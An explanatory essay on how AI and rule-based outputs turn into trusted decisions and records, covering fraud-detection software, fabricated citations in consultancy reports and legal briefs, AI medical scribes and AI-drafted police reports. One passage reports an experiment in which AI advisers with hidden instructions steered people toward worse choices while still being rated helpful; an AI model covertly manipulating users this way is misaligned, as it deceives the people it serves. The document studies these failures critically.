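Institutions were turning software outputs into decisions well before language models. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched for fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers' records. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who earned wages in January, lost the job in February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while on benefits. The system sent questionnaires and could find a person guilty of fraud if it received no reply in time. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

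The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The system had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85 per cent of those (roughly 34,000) were wrong. An earlier review of part of this group had put the error rate at 93 per cent. Employees had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those (nearly 10,000) were also wrong.

The error rates suggest that an employee's involvement did not make a fraud finding trustworthy. We can't conclude that human involvement halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to employees at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. An employee who played "some part" in a finding may also have done very little. A finding carried the same weight for the claimant, and for the officials who seized wages and tax refunds to collect the penalties, whether or not an employee had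 looked at it.

At Cigna, a large American health insurer, a doctor signed every refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a Cigna system called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Claims that didn't match went to the company's doctors, who could refuse them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to open a patient's file, let alone make a medical judgement about it.

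Cigna objected to this account. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that helped it pay doctors faster, and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so a refusal did not stop anyone from getting care. The patient could still be left with the bill. If the rule was sound and the codes were right, longer reviews might have changed few of the results. But in that case the rule determined the results, and the doctor's sign-off made it look as if someone had made a medical judgement when nobody had.

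Both systems were rule-based automation, so their error rates are no evidence of how often a language model is wrong. A fixed rule also fails consistently, so an engineer who finds the fault can trace the cases it affected, while a language model's mistakes are less uniform. The way the institutions used the results is still relevant to language models. They made it quick to accept an output, and people later in the process treated it as a finding of fraud or a doctor's opinion. AI adds a fluent explanation written for the particular case, which neither system had. A Cigna doctor who wanted a reason had to open the file, but a reviewer of an AI draft gets the reason with the recommendation and may feel less need to check the file.

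### When following the system is right

People should often follow a system that knows more than they do. A doctor doesn't repeat a laboratory's potassium test before acting on it, and a procurement director who has never run a bus company may do well to accept a good ranking. The farm study partly supports this. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An analyst who refused its help on principle would probably have done worse work and taken longer.

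So the problem is reviewers deferring just as often when the system is wrong as when it is right, not a high rate of agreement in itself. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it.

| Reviewer | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones overridden | Total overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides mostly wrong ones | 45 | 60 | 105 | 915 |
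| Overrides one in ten at random | 90 | 10 | 100 | 820 |

The last two reviewers override the system about equally often, but one improves the results and the other does more harm than a reviewer who accepts everything. A manager who counted only overrides would think they were equally careful.

The farm trial can't place its analysts in this table, because both options were defensible and following the agent was never an error. But their choices did change with a signal that contained no information about which option was better. Testing for harmful deference requires a question with a better and a worse answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. Their 233 participants rated four options in an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting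 an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option raised the odds that participants preferred it by roughly five to eight times.

In the financial decisions, 97.5 per cent of participants called an adviser without a hidden aim helpful. The figure was 87 per cent for an adviser with only a hidden instruction and 79 per cent for one that also used influence tactics. Bad advice lowered the advisers' ratings, but far too little to protect most people. These were consumer and personal choices, though, and a professional might do better in a familiar field.

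A little evidence suggests that they can. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes how 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. With 20 participants this is only suggestive, and it seems to conflict with the farm trial, where experience gave no reliable protection. The tasks may explain the difference. An expert can find the fault in an invalid solution, but neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is a mistaken choice of measure, so a reviewer who searches the analysis for mistakes will approve it whichever one the agent favoured.

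## How a draft becomes a public claim

Checking that a paper exists is easier than checking that yield per hectare was the right measure, because almost anyone can look up a paper. Even so, consultants, officials, lawyers and journalists have all released documents with invented sources or quotations in the past two years. Many had gone through several people who could have found the fault in minutes.

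Suppose a consultant drafts a report with an AI research tool. A manager approves it, a government department accepts it, and the department's web team publishes it. The consultant expects the manager to catch mistakes, while the manager assumes the consultant opened the sources. The department relies on the well-known firm it paid to get the facts right, and the web team assumes that text the department has approved is ready. If each of the four independently caught half of the false references, about 6 per cent would reach the public. If each caught only a tenth, because they assumed the others were checking, about 66 per cent would.

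Academic reviewers can also miss AI errors before publication. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, analysed more than 4,000 papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found references apparently invented by AI in at least 53 of them, a little over 1 per cent. At least three reviewers were responsible for each paper, but none stopped the false references. They may have concentrated on the methods and left the bibliography to the authors. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) mentions research that found service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

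### KPMG's report on AI agents

The consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* on 28 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). One section presented case studies of how named companies and public bodies were using AI agents, supported by 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked all 45 and found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 gave a paraphrased title or invented details for an identifiable source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

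Some of the case studies were also false. One described the Austrian electricity company Verbund using AI agents for real-time analytics that included smart appliances and electric vehicles. The closest match for its citation was a press release about Verbund's venture-capital arm funding a Swedish startup, with no mention of agents, appliances or vehicles. The apparent source for the claim that a Japanese railway used agents to predict disruption was a 2019 press release, published years before such agents were on sale. The article cited for the Dutch telecoms company KPN used "agents" to mean people, not AI systems.

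GPTZero compared the 33 traceable sources with the text they were meant to support and judged that 12 supported it, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the text, while six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinated matched one that fully supported it. These are small numbers and one company's judgements, but they suggest that checking only whether each source existed would have let false claims through.

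After the authors and managers finished the text, KPMG's national firms issued local versions that differed mainly in the foreword and contact details. Each firm had a chance to check the claims, and each foreword made the report look more trustworthy. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it in conversations with users.

GPTZero published its findings on 12 June 2026. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The claims had been public for seven and a half months, although an email to any of those four organisations might have exposed them. After the withdrawal, the newspaper articles still had to be corrected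 separately.

KPMG's writers are strongly suspected of using AI. GPTZero argues that a person would not paraphrase titles so consistently or mistake a topic for an author, and its detection software rated several case studies as probably AI-generated. But GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, and the AI Incident Database lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. The evidence that the claims were false is much firmer, because it comes from the organisations the claims were about.

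### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Deloitte's clients received the reports before the public did, so they also had a chance to catch the errors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two cases. One was a 237-page report for the Australian government on enforcing the conditions for welfare payments, which cost $290,000 and appeared in July 2025. It cited academic papers that don't exist and quoted words that don't appear in the federal court judgment it attributed them to.

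A researcher spotted the errors. By October, about three months after publication, the government's website had a revised version in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, to help create the report. The firm also had to repay part of the fee.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released the other report, 526 pages on shortages of nurses and doctors, in May 2025. The province paid just under $1.6 million for it in eight instalments, but the payments are not evidence that an official looked up the references. Six months after the release, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, was named as a co-author of a paper that does not exist, and she had worked with only three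 of the six other people named.

Deloitte's Canadian firm said it had not used AI to write the report, but had used it selectively to support a small number of research citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. The original report was still on the government's website two days after the errors were exposed. Deloitte has admitted using AI in both cases, but its admissions don't identify which of the false references came from the software.

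### A report by a government itself

Governments have also made this mistake without a consultant. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) surveys five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents and embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

On 22 May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The White House replaced the file that day, and according to GPTZero, its press secretary blamed "formatting issues". Some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. This is good evidence that somebody used the software for those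 references, but officials did not confirm it.

The errors in Kennedy's report lasted a week, while those in KPMG's lasted more than seven months. This may be partly because reporters and scientists had political reasons to read Kennedy's report closely, while few people had a motive to check a consultancy's account of an Austrian electricity company.

### What counts as a correction

Deloitte wrote in the revised Australian report that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. This could be true, since a consultant may reach a conclusion from sound evidence and then ask an AI tool for a few more references that the conclusion does not depend on. But readers of the original could not tell which references mattered, and the Newfoundland report used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses, where a false input could change the conclusion. To show that a finding still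 holds, a firm has to redo the analysis without the false source and publish the result.

Courts have been stricter about this. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that the cases were supposed to prove. A federal court in Oregon called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who likewise took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false legal propositions. In another case, covered in Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

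### Court filings

Lawyers' false citations are the best-documented example of AI errors becoming public claims, because an opponent reads every filing and judges publish their rulings. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases in November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

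The database does not show how common the problem is. It omits false citations that no court noticed, and includes some decisions where someone alleged AI use but no one confirmed it, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. In October Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 of which listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A larger number of American entries, 885, involved people who represented themselves.

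Charlotin's figures for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure is 117 so far, but it covers less than two months and may rise as he finds more decisions.

Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike in invalid case citations after generative AI became common. Roughly 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before that, so a wrong citation by itself is weak evidence of AI use. The steady rate doesn't rule out AI as a source of errors, because the researchers also found it very hard to tell hallucinations from human mistakes at that scale.

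The Nebraska Supreme Court has dealt with that uncertainty twice in 2026. In March, it ruled on a father's appeal in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*. His lawyer had signed and filed a brief in July 2025 with invented cases, invented quotations and real cases that did not support his points. The mother's side reported the problem 26 days later and supplied a chart of examples. The lawyer denied using AI and partly blamed a cracked laptop screen. The court decided that its analysis was the same with or without AI, struck the brief and dismissed the appeal. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, the lawyer admitted using generative AI days after denying it at the hearing.

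In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that she admitted checking too little and could not explain where the cases came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine their origin. It repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, removed the two citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

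The lawyer's denial in *Prososki* was false, but that is no evidence against the lawyer in *Smith*. An AI incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* with generative AI as the system involved, though it accurately reported the lawyer's denial. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin, so the case should not have been listed. It is unclear whether a person or a program made that mistake.

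### Newsrooms

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI mistakes kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In one case, the New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a direct quotation. Even a fair summary of a politician's views can become false when someone puts quotation marks around it. An editor would have caught the error by asking for the recording or transcript, but not by judging only whether the words sounded like Poilievre.

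Editors at the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under an invented author's name. They became suspicious only when the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. A year earlier, Wired's editors had also missed a fake freelance journalist, whom the magazine caught through a payment record.

Other entries on the list involve broken rules rather than known falsehoods. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its policy, but that doesn't mean that anything in them was wrong. The *Smith* brief contained proven falsehoods, with no proof of AI use. An organisation that counts both cases as "AI errors" will learn little about how often AI misleads its readers.

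### Why false citations dominate the known cases

The people who exposed these errors had something to check and usually a reason to check it. Tomblin Murphy knew what she had written, and the mother's lawyers in Nebraska stood to gain from exposing a flawed brief. An invented source is also easy to prove because critics can check whether the journal published the article, whereas they can dispute an interpretation for years.

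Other errors are harder for an outsider to find. The table below adapts a classification from *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free database of American cases.

| Error in a legal brief | What someone needs to find it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A free search |
| A real case that does not support the point | Time to read the case carefully |
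| A real case that a later court set aside | A citator, which tracks what happened to each decision |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | Knowledge of the client and the case |

Suppose 100 documents contain an invented source and 300 misstate a real one. If outsiders expose half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second, the public will hear of 50 documents with invented sources and 15 with misstated ones. Invented sources would make up 77 per cent of the known cases but only 25 per cent of all cases.

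Those numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But there are signs that subtler errors matter. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or left out strong arguments from earlier filings. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If so, part of the fall in Charlotin's figures could come from errors becoming harder to spot, although better models remain a plausible explanation.

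Errors of fact can be equally hard to see without the right document. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT produced a summary of the trial with invented witnesses and testimony, which a member of the public could not have detected with a search engine. The lawyer admitted that he had not compared the summary with the transcript (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

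A draft may mislead through its emphasis even if it contains no false statement. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. Every fact in such a statement might match the interviews, even though its tone came from the officer's prompt. The appeal judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

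### Checking claim by claim

Checking each factual claim in a draft separately against its source is a better way to review it than reading it from beginning to end. Reading it through mainly tests whether it makes sense, and invented material usually makes sense too.

1. **List the factual claims.** Start from the sentences and not the reference list, because some false claims have no reference. KPMG's report also described the Emirates airline's "Sara" as a chatbot that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant and can't change bookings. A long sentence may need several entries. The one about Verbund claimed that the company used AI agents, that they worked in real time and that they dealt with household appliances.
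2. **Open each source.** The checker needs the original document, since a search result or an AI summary may repeat the error. Someone who looked for confirmation of KPMG's claims could have found them in a newspaper or a chatbot's answer and mistaken KPMG's own words for a second source.
3. **Confirm that the source supports the sentence.** KPMG's report gave 55 per cent as the share of chief executives who ranked AI as "their top investment priority". A KPMG survey published the same month gave 71 per cent for those who considered it "a top investment priority". Both could be right, because an executive can have several top priorities, so the checker would have to find the survey question behind each number. If a source fails, the writer has to find real support or change the claim, since deleting only the reference leaves the claim in place.
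4. **Record who checked.** The entry should give the checker's name, the date, the version of the draft and the passage that supports the claim. A manager can then see which claims nobody has checked, and can test a few entries by opening the same passages.

Checking KPMG's 45 citations at ten minutes each would have taken seven and a half hours, about one working day. That is a reasonable amount of time for a report that several national firms intended to publish, but too long for a newsroom with an hour to spare. An editor with so little time can start with quotations, numbers and claims about named people or organisations, which do the most direct harm if they are false.

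The method works poorly for omissions, because a claim the writer left out never gets onto the list. People named in the draft can help find them. If KPMG had sent Transport for London the paragraph about its use of AI, someone there could have corrected the false statement and pointed out what was missing.

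## How a generated text becomes a record that others trust

Transport for London's managers knew how they used AI, so they could have corrected KPMG's paragraph. The people described in medical notes and police reports could also correct them, but they may never see the text, and strangers may rely on it for years.

Suppose a patient phones a doctor about a rash and an AI system drafts the note. The draft describes the rash under the heading "Examination", and the doctor signs it. Doctors use that heading for what they have observed, so a colleague who opens the file two years later will assume the doctor saw the rash. The colleague can't tell that software wrote the description from the patient's words. If the colleague refers the patient to a dermatologist, the description may go into the referral letter and then into the dermatologist's notes. Anyone who reads the whole file will find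 three documents that agree, and may not realise that they all rely on one phone call.

The file lacks provenance, a record of which system produced a statement, what sources it used, and who changed or approved the statement. The signature shows only who approved the text, not which sentences the doctor wrote or which ones describe something the doctor saw.

### What three AI scribes wrote

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. Fifty-seven consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

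An AI model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript, and were told to reject each candidate if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 errors in 177 notes, so 31.3 per cent of the notes had at least one verified error (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

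No clinician had corrected these draft notes, so 31.3 per cent is not the share of faulty notes in patients' files. Clinicians also didn't write their own notes on the same consultations, so the census can't show whether the scribes did worse than doctors would have.

Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The researchers found this in ten consultations. In one, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. The description may well have been accurate, since the patient could see the rash, but the note wrongly presented the patient's account as the clinician's finding.

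The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. When one patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved the clinician's specified maximum dose of paracetamol. Where a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe filled the gap with "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. This could delay care if the next doctor looks for the result instead of ordering the test.

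Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic. The researchers gave the products no patient records, whereas many clinics' systems would supply the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8 per cent. The share also varied with the material, from 43.4 per cent for the British recordings to 13.5 per cent for ten of the scenarios the researchers wrote.

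The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and gains if buyers worry about errors. But the researchers used none of Composo's commercial products in the census, and they published their prompts and every finding. They withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which errors the models had upheld. A physician on Fox's team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the two also accepted all 13 of the candidate errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

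### How the instructions changed the count

The researchers also measured how much the count depended on their instructions to the reviewing models. They had the stricter of the two models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, this time under a lenient instruction to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

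| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, given the lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Adding a second model and a tiebreak raised it by one percentage point, although this looks like a much bigger change to the method.

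Neither instruction gives the true error rate. If a scribe puts a fact under the wrong heading, a strict reviewer can defend the note as complete because the fact is there, while a lenient reviewer would want it moved to where a doctor will look. In this sample, the full panel upheld 4.3 per cent of such candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5 per cent. A company's low error rate and a hospital's high one could therefore come from the same notes. Fox and colleagues report that NHS England requires organisations to get an error rate from the supplier before adopting a scribe, but it supplies no standard for measuring one. A hospital should ask to see the reviewers' instructions along with the rate.

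The instruction to reject anything arguable probably hid many omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have included a fact is a matter of judgement. The models upheld 24.6 per cent of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1 per cent of the suspected omissions. Omissions made up 23.1 per cent of the verified errors, compared with 54 to 86 per cent in earlier audits by people. AI checkers are also poor at noticing what a note leaves out.

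### Five notes in a row

A patient with a long-term illness soon accumulates notes. Suppose nobody corrects them and each has a 31.3 per cent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that five notes are all sound is 0.687⁵, or about 15 per cent, so the chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.687⁵ ≈ 0.85.

With the 24.8 per cent rate, the result would be 76 per cent.

Clinicians do correct some drafts. If they fixed half of the faulty ones, the rate would fall to about 15.7 per cent per note, and the chance that at least one of five notes would be faulty would be 57 per cent. How many errors clinicians actually catch matters a great deal in Great Britain, because the regulator doesn't count a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary.

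It is also doubtful that faults in a patient's notes are independent of each other. A patient who speaks quietly, or always phones from a noisy bus, may get a faulty note nearly every time. Suppose half of all patients have a 60 per cent chance of a faulty note at each consultation and the other half have a 2.6 per cent chance. The average is still 31.3 per cent, but only about 56 per cent of patients would have at least one faulty note in five. That is fewer patients than if faults were independent, but they would have more faulty notes each, on average.

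Copied entries are also not independent evidence. Doctors copied text between notes long before AI, and Fox and colleagues cite research from 2010 that found 54 to 78 per cent duplication across successive notes in hospital records. Some copying is useful, since a real penicillin allergy belongs wherever a doctor will look for it. But if doctors copy the false aspirin allergy from the first note into each new one, the fifth doctor will find it in four earlier notes. That doctor might reasonably consider four entries more convincing than one, although all of them rest on the same inaudible answer. If the patient denies the allergy and the doctor corrects it in the new note, the four older notes will still list it.

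### Police reports from body-camera audio

Some readers of a police report, unlike those of a medical note, will use it against the person it describes. Prosecutors rely on police reports to choose charges and negotiate pleas. According to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve a case.

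The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, and hundreds of American police departments use it. The software transcribes the camera's audio. The officer enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether anyone was arrested, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript and those details. The narrative usually describes the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and why the officer was suspicious. It also contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and signs it.

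Draft One doesn't process the video, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. If a man silently drops a bag behind a car, the draft can't include it unless somebody mentions it aloud. The US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local police, notes that officers are encouraged to narrate events as they happen. That helps, but the record then depends on what an officer thought to say at the time.

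Background sound can also get into a report. In Heber City, Utah, a drafting tool picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing nearby and reported that an officer had turned into a frog (Techdirt, *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, 2026). No reader would believe that sentence, so it was unlikely to do much harm, but a misheard name or address would look ordinary. Such errors may also be more common for some speakers. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, cites studies in which speech recognition was much less accurate for African American Vernacular English.

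Fradella and White describe an ABC News report from October 2026 about an Australian test in which an officer tried Draft One on a past case. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer said that in the footage she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught this serious error, and nobody was harmed because it was only a test. But the false sentence was fluent and fitted a case about a hidden gun, so a prosecutor with only the report would have had no reason to question it.

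Police in Hertfordshire, England, piloted different software, which turned interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* found hallucinations in the first version's output. The statements were also harder to read than the ones officers wrote. Victims have to check their statements before signing them, and they are less likely to notice a mistake in a text that is hard to read.

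### What Axon says for it

Axon promotes Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Its product sheet, *Draft One*, promises that officers will save several hours a week, and a company press release quoted an officer who put the saving at 82 per cent. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Man's Hand* with 85 police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then compared how long the officers took over 755 reports. Before the trial, a report had taken about 55 minutes on average. The researchers designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, but they found no significant difference in those reports or in 6,084 reports over a full year.

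Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing the drafts cut into the time they saved on writing, according to the EFF. A sergeant in Heber City, however, told a television station that AI report writing saved him six to eight hours a week. That figure is his own estimate, whereas the Manchester study used timestamps.

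If checking a report takes roughly as long as writing one, a department needs another reason to buy the tool, such as better reports. The Manchester trial didn't measure accuracy. In a later blind study, 92 police reviewers rated AI-assisted reports less accurate, as the ACLU notes, although overall quality scores showed no reliable difference.

Axon also argues that a person remains in charge, because an officer reviews and approves every report. On whether courts will accept the drafts, Axon says that reports are not usually direct evidence and mostly help officers refresh their memory before testifying, and that anyone who doubts a report can check the footage. It adds that officers already phone in reports for someone else to write up, then sign them.

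The footage is an advantage over medical notes, since few consultations leave a recording a later doctor could play. But it protects a defendant only if someone watches it, and a lawyer whose client is about to accept a plea may not have time. The phoned-in report is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it starts from what the officer chose to say about the incident, whereas Draft One starts from everything the microphone picked up, including sound from the film. The point about memory may even count against the product, because an officer who refreshes a faded memory with a faulty draft could end up remembering the draft instead of the incident.

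Some police forces try to make sure that officers do more than click to approve a draft. Canada's federal police are testing Draft One and require officers to change at least 10 per cent of each draft and sign off before submitting the report, according to Unpublished's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026). An officer could meet that requirement by filling in the gaps and rephrasing the opening, but still leave in a threat that the AI invented.

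### California's SB 524

If the false sentence about threats did reach a court, the defence would want to know whether the software or the officer invented it. The EFF investigated Draft One and found no record that would show which. Without one, an officer accused of lying could blame the software, and the department couldn't tell whether to retrain the officer or complain to Axon.

California has tried to fill this gap with SB 524. The governor signed the law on 10 October 2025, making California the second state, after Utah, to regulate AI-written police reports, according to Ferguson, a law professor. If an officer uses AI for any part of an official report, the report must name each AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the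 facts are true, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 524*.

The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and what footage they gave it. ETO, a research project that tracks AI laws, notes that the first draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The EFF supported the bill partly because judges and defence lawyers could compare the draft with the final text and see who wrote what.

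In the example, if the threat is in both the draft and the signed report, the software introduced it and the officer failed to remove it. If the draft has "no threats" and the report has "threats", the officer made the change. Someone still has to watch the footage to find out what the woman said, but the audit trail identifies the recording.

The disclosure sentence is less useful by itself. It doesn't identify which facts to doubt, and if most reports carry it, people will probably stop noticing it. A prosecutor who summarises the report in a letter to the defence may also leave the disclosure out.

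In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that companies that sell police both drafting tools and other technology have a reason to influence what the reports contain. They could train the AI to leave out their other products or mention them only favourably. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that a company has done it. But if one did, comparing the first draft with the final report would not reveal it, because the two would match.

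### Wikipedia and the copies

Wikipedia already keeps much of the history that SB 524 requires police to keep. Each article has a public list of edits, where anyone can see who added a sentence and when. The list doesn't show whether that person wrote the sentence or pasted it from a chatbot.

Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia have tightened their rules on AI-generated text. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it had clear signs of unreviewed AI text, such as remarks addressed to the chatbot's user or references that don't exist. In March 2026 they adopted a broader rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they check the edits and the model adds no content. They may also use a model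 to help translate an article from another language edition if they follow the site's guidance on translation.

The broader rule bans generated text even when it is accurate. This suits an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because a contributor can generate a page in a minute, while a volunteer may need an afternoon to check its sources. The ban moves some of that work back to the contributor, but it is hard to enforce against someone who removes the obvious signs that the text was generated.

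A case from before chatbots, described by Eric Randall in the *New Yorker* in 2014, shows how widely one unchecked sentence can spread. In July 2008 a student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up as a private joke. It spread to hundreds of websites, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago Press. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for the nickname.

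An editor could delete the nickname from Wikipedia in seconds, but the book and the newspapers would still contain it. Wikipedia has no list of everyone who has copied a sentence, so its editors couldn't warn them. Copies seldom link to the version they came from, so their readers don't know where to look for a correction. The copies can also bring the error back, because an editor who finds the *Telegraph* article might restore the nickname in good faith and cite the article as a respectable source.

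The same thing can happen with the false aspirin allergy. The clinic corrects its note, but the hospital still has last year's referral letter. If a scribe at the hospital drafts from earlier documents, it may put the allergy into a new note, with a new date and another doctor's signature. Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping allergies in a single list that every note displays, so that one correction changes them all. Each entry can also show where it came from, for example "patient's answer by phone, drafted by software, not confirmed". These measures work only within the hospital's own system. When a letter has already gone out, someone has to know who received it and send a correction, and each recipient has to find and change their own copies.

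## What reviewers catch and what they miss

A false allergy is easiest to correct before the doctor signs the note, when there is only one copy. But the number of errors a doctor catches doesn't show how good a reviewer the doctor is, because someone who objected to every note would catch every error and still be useless as a reviewer.

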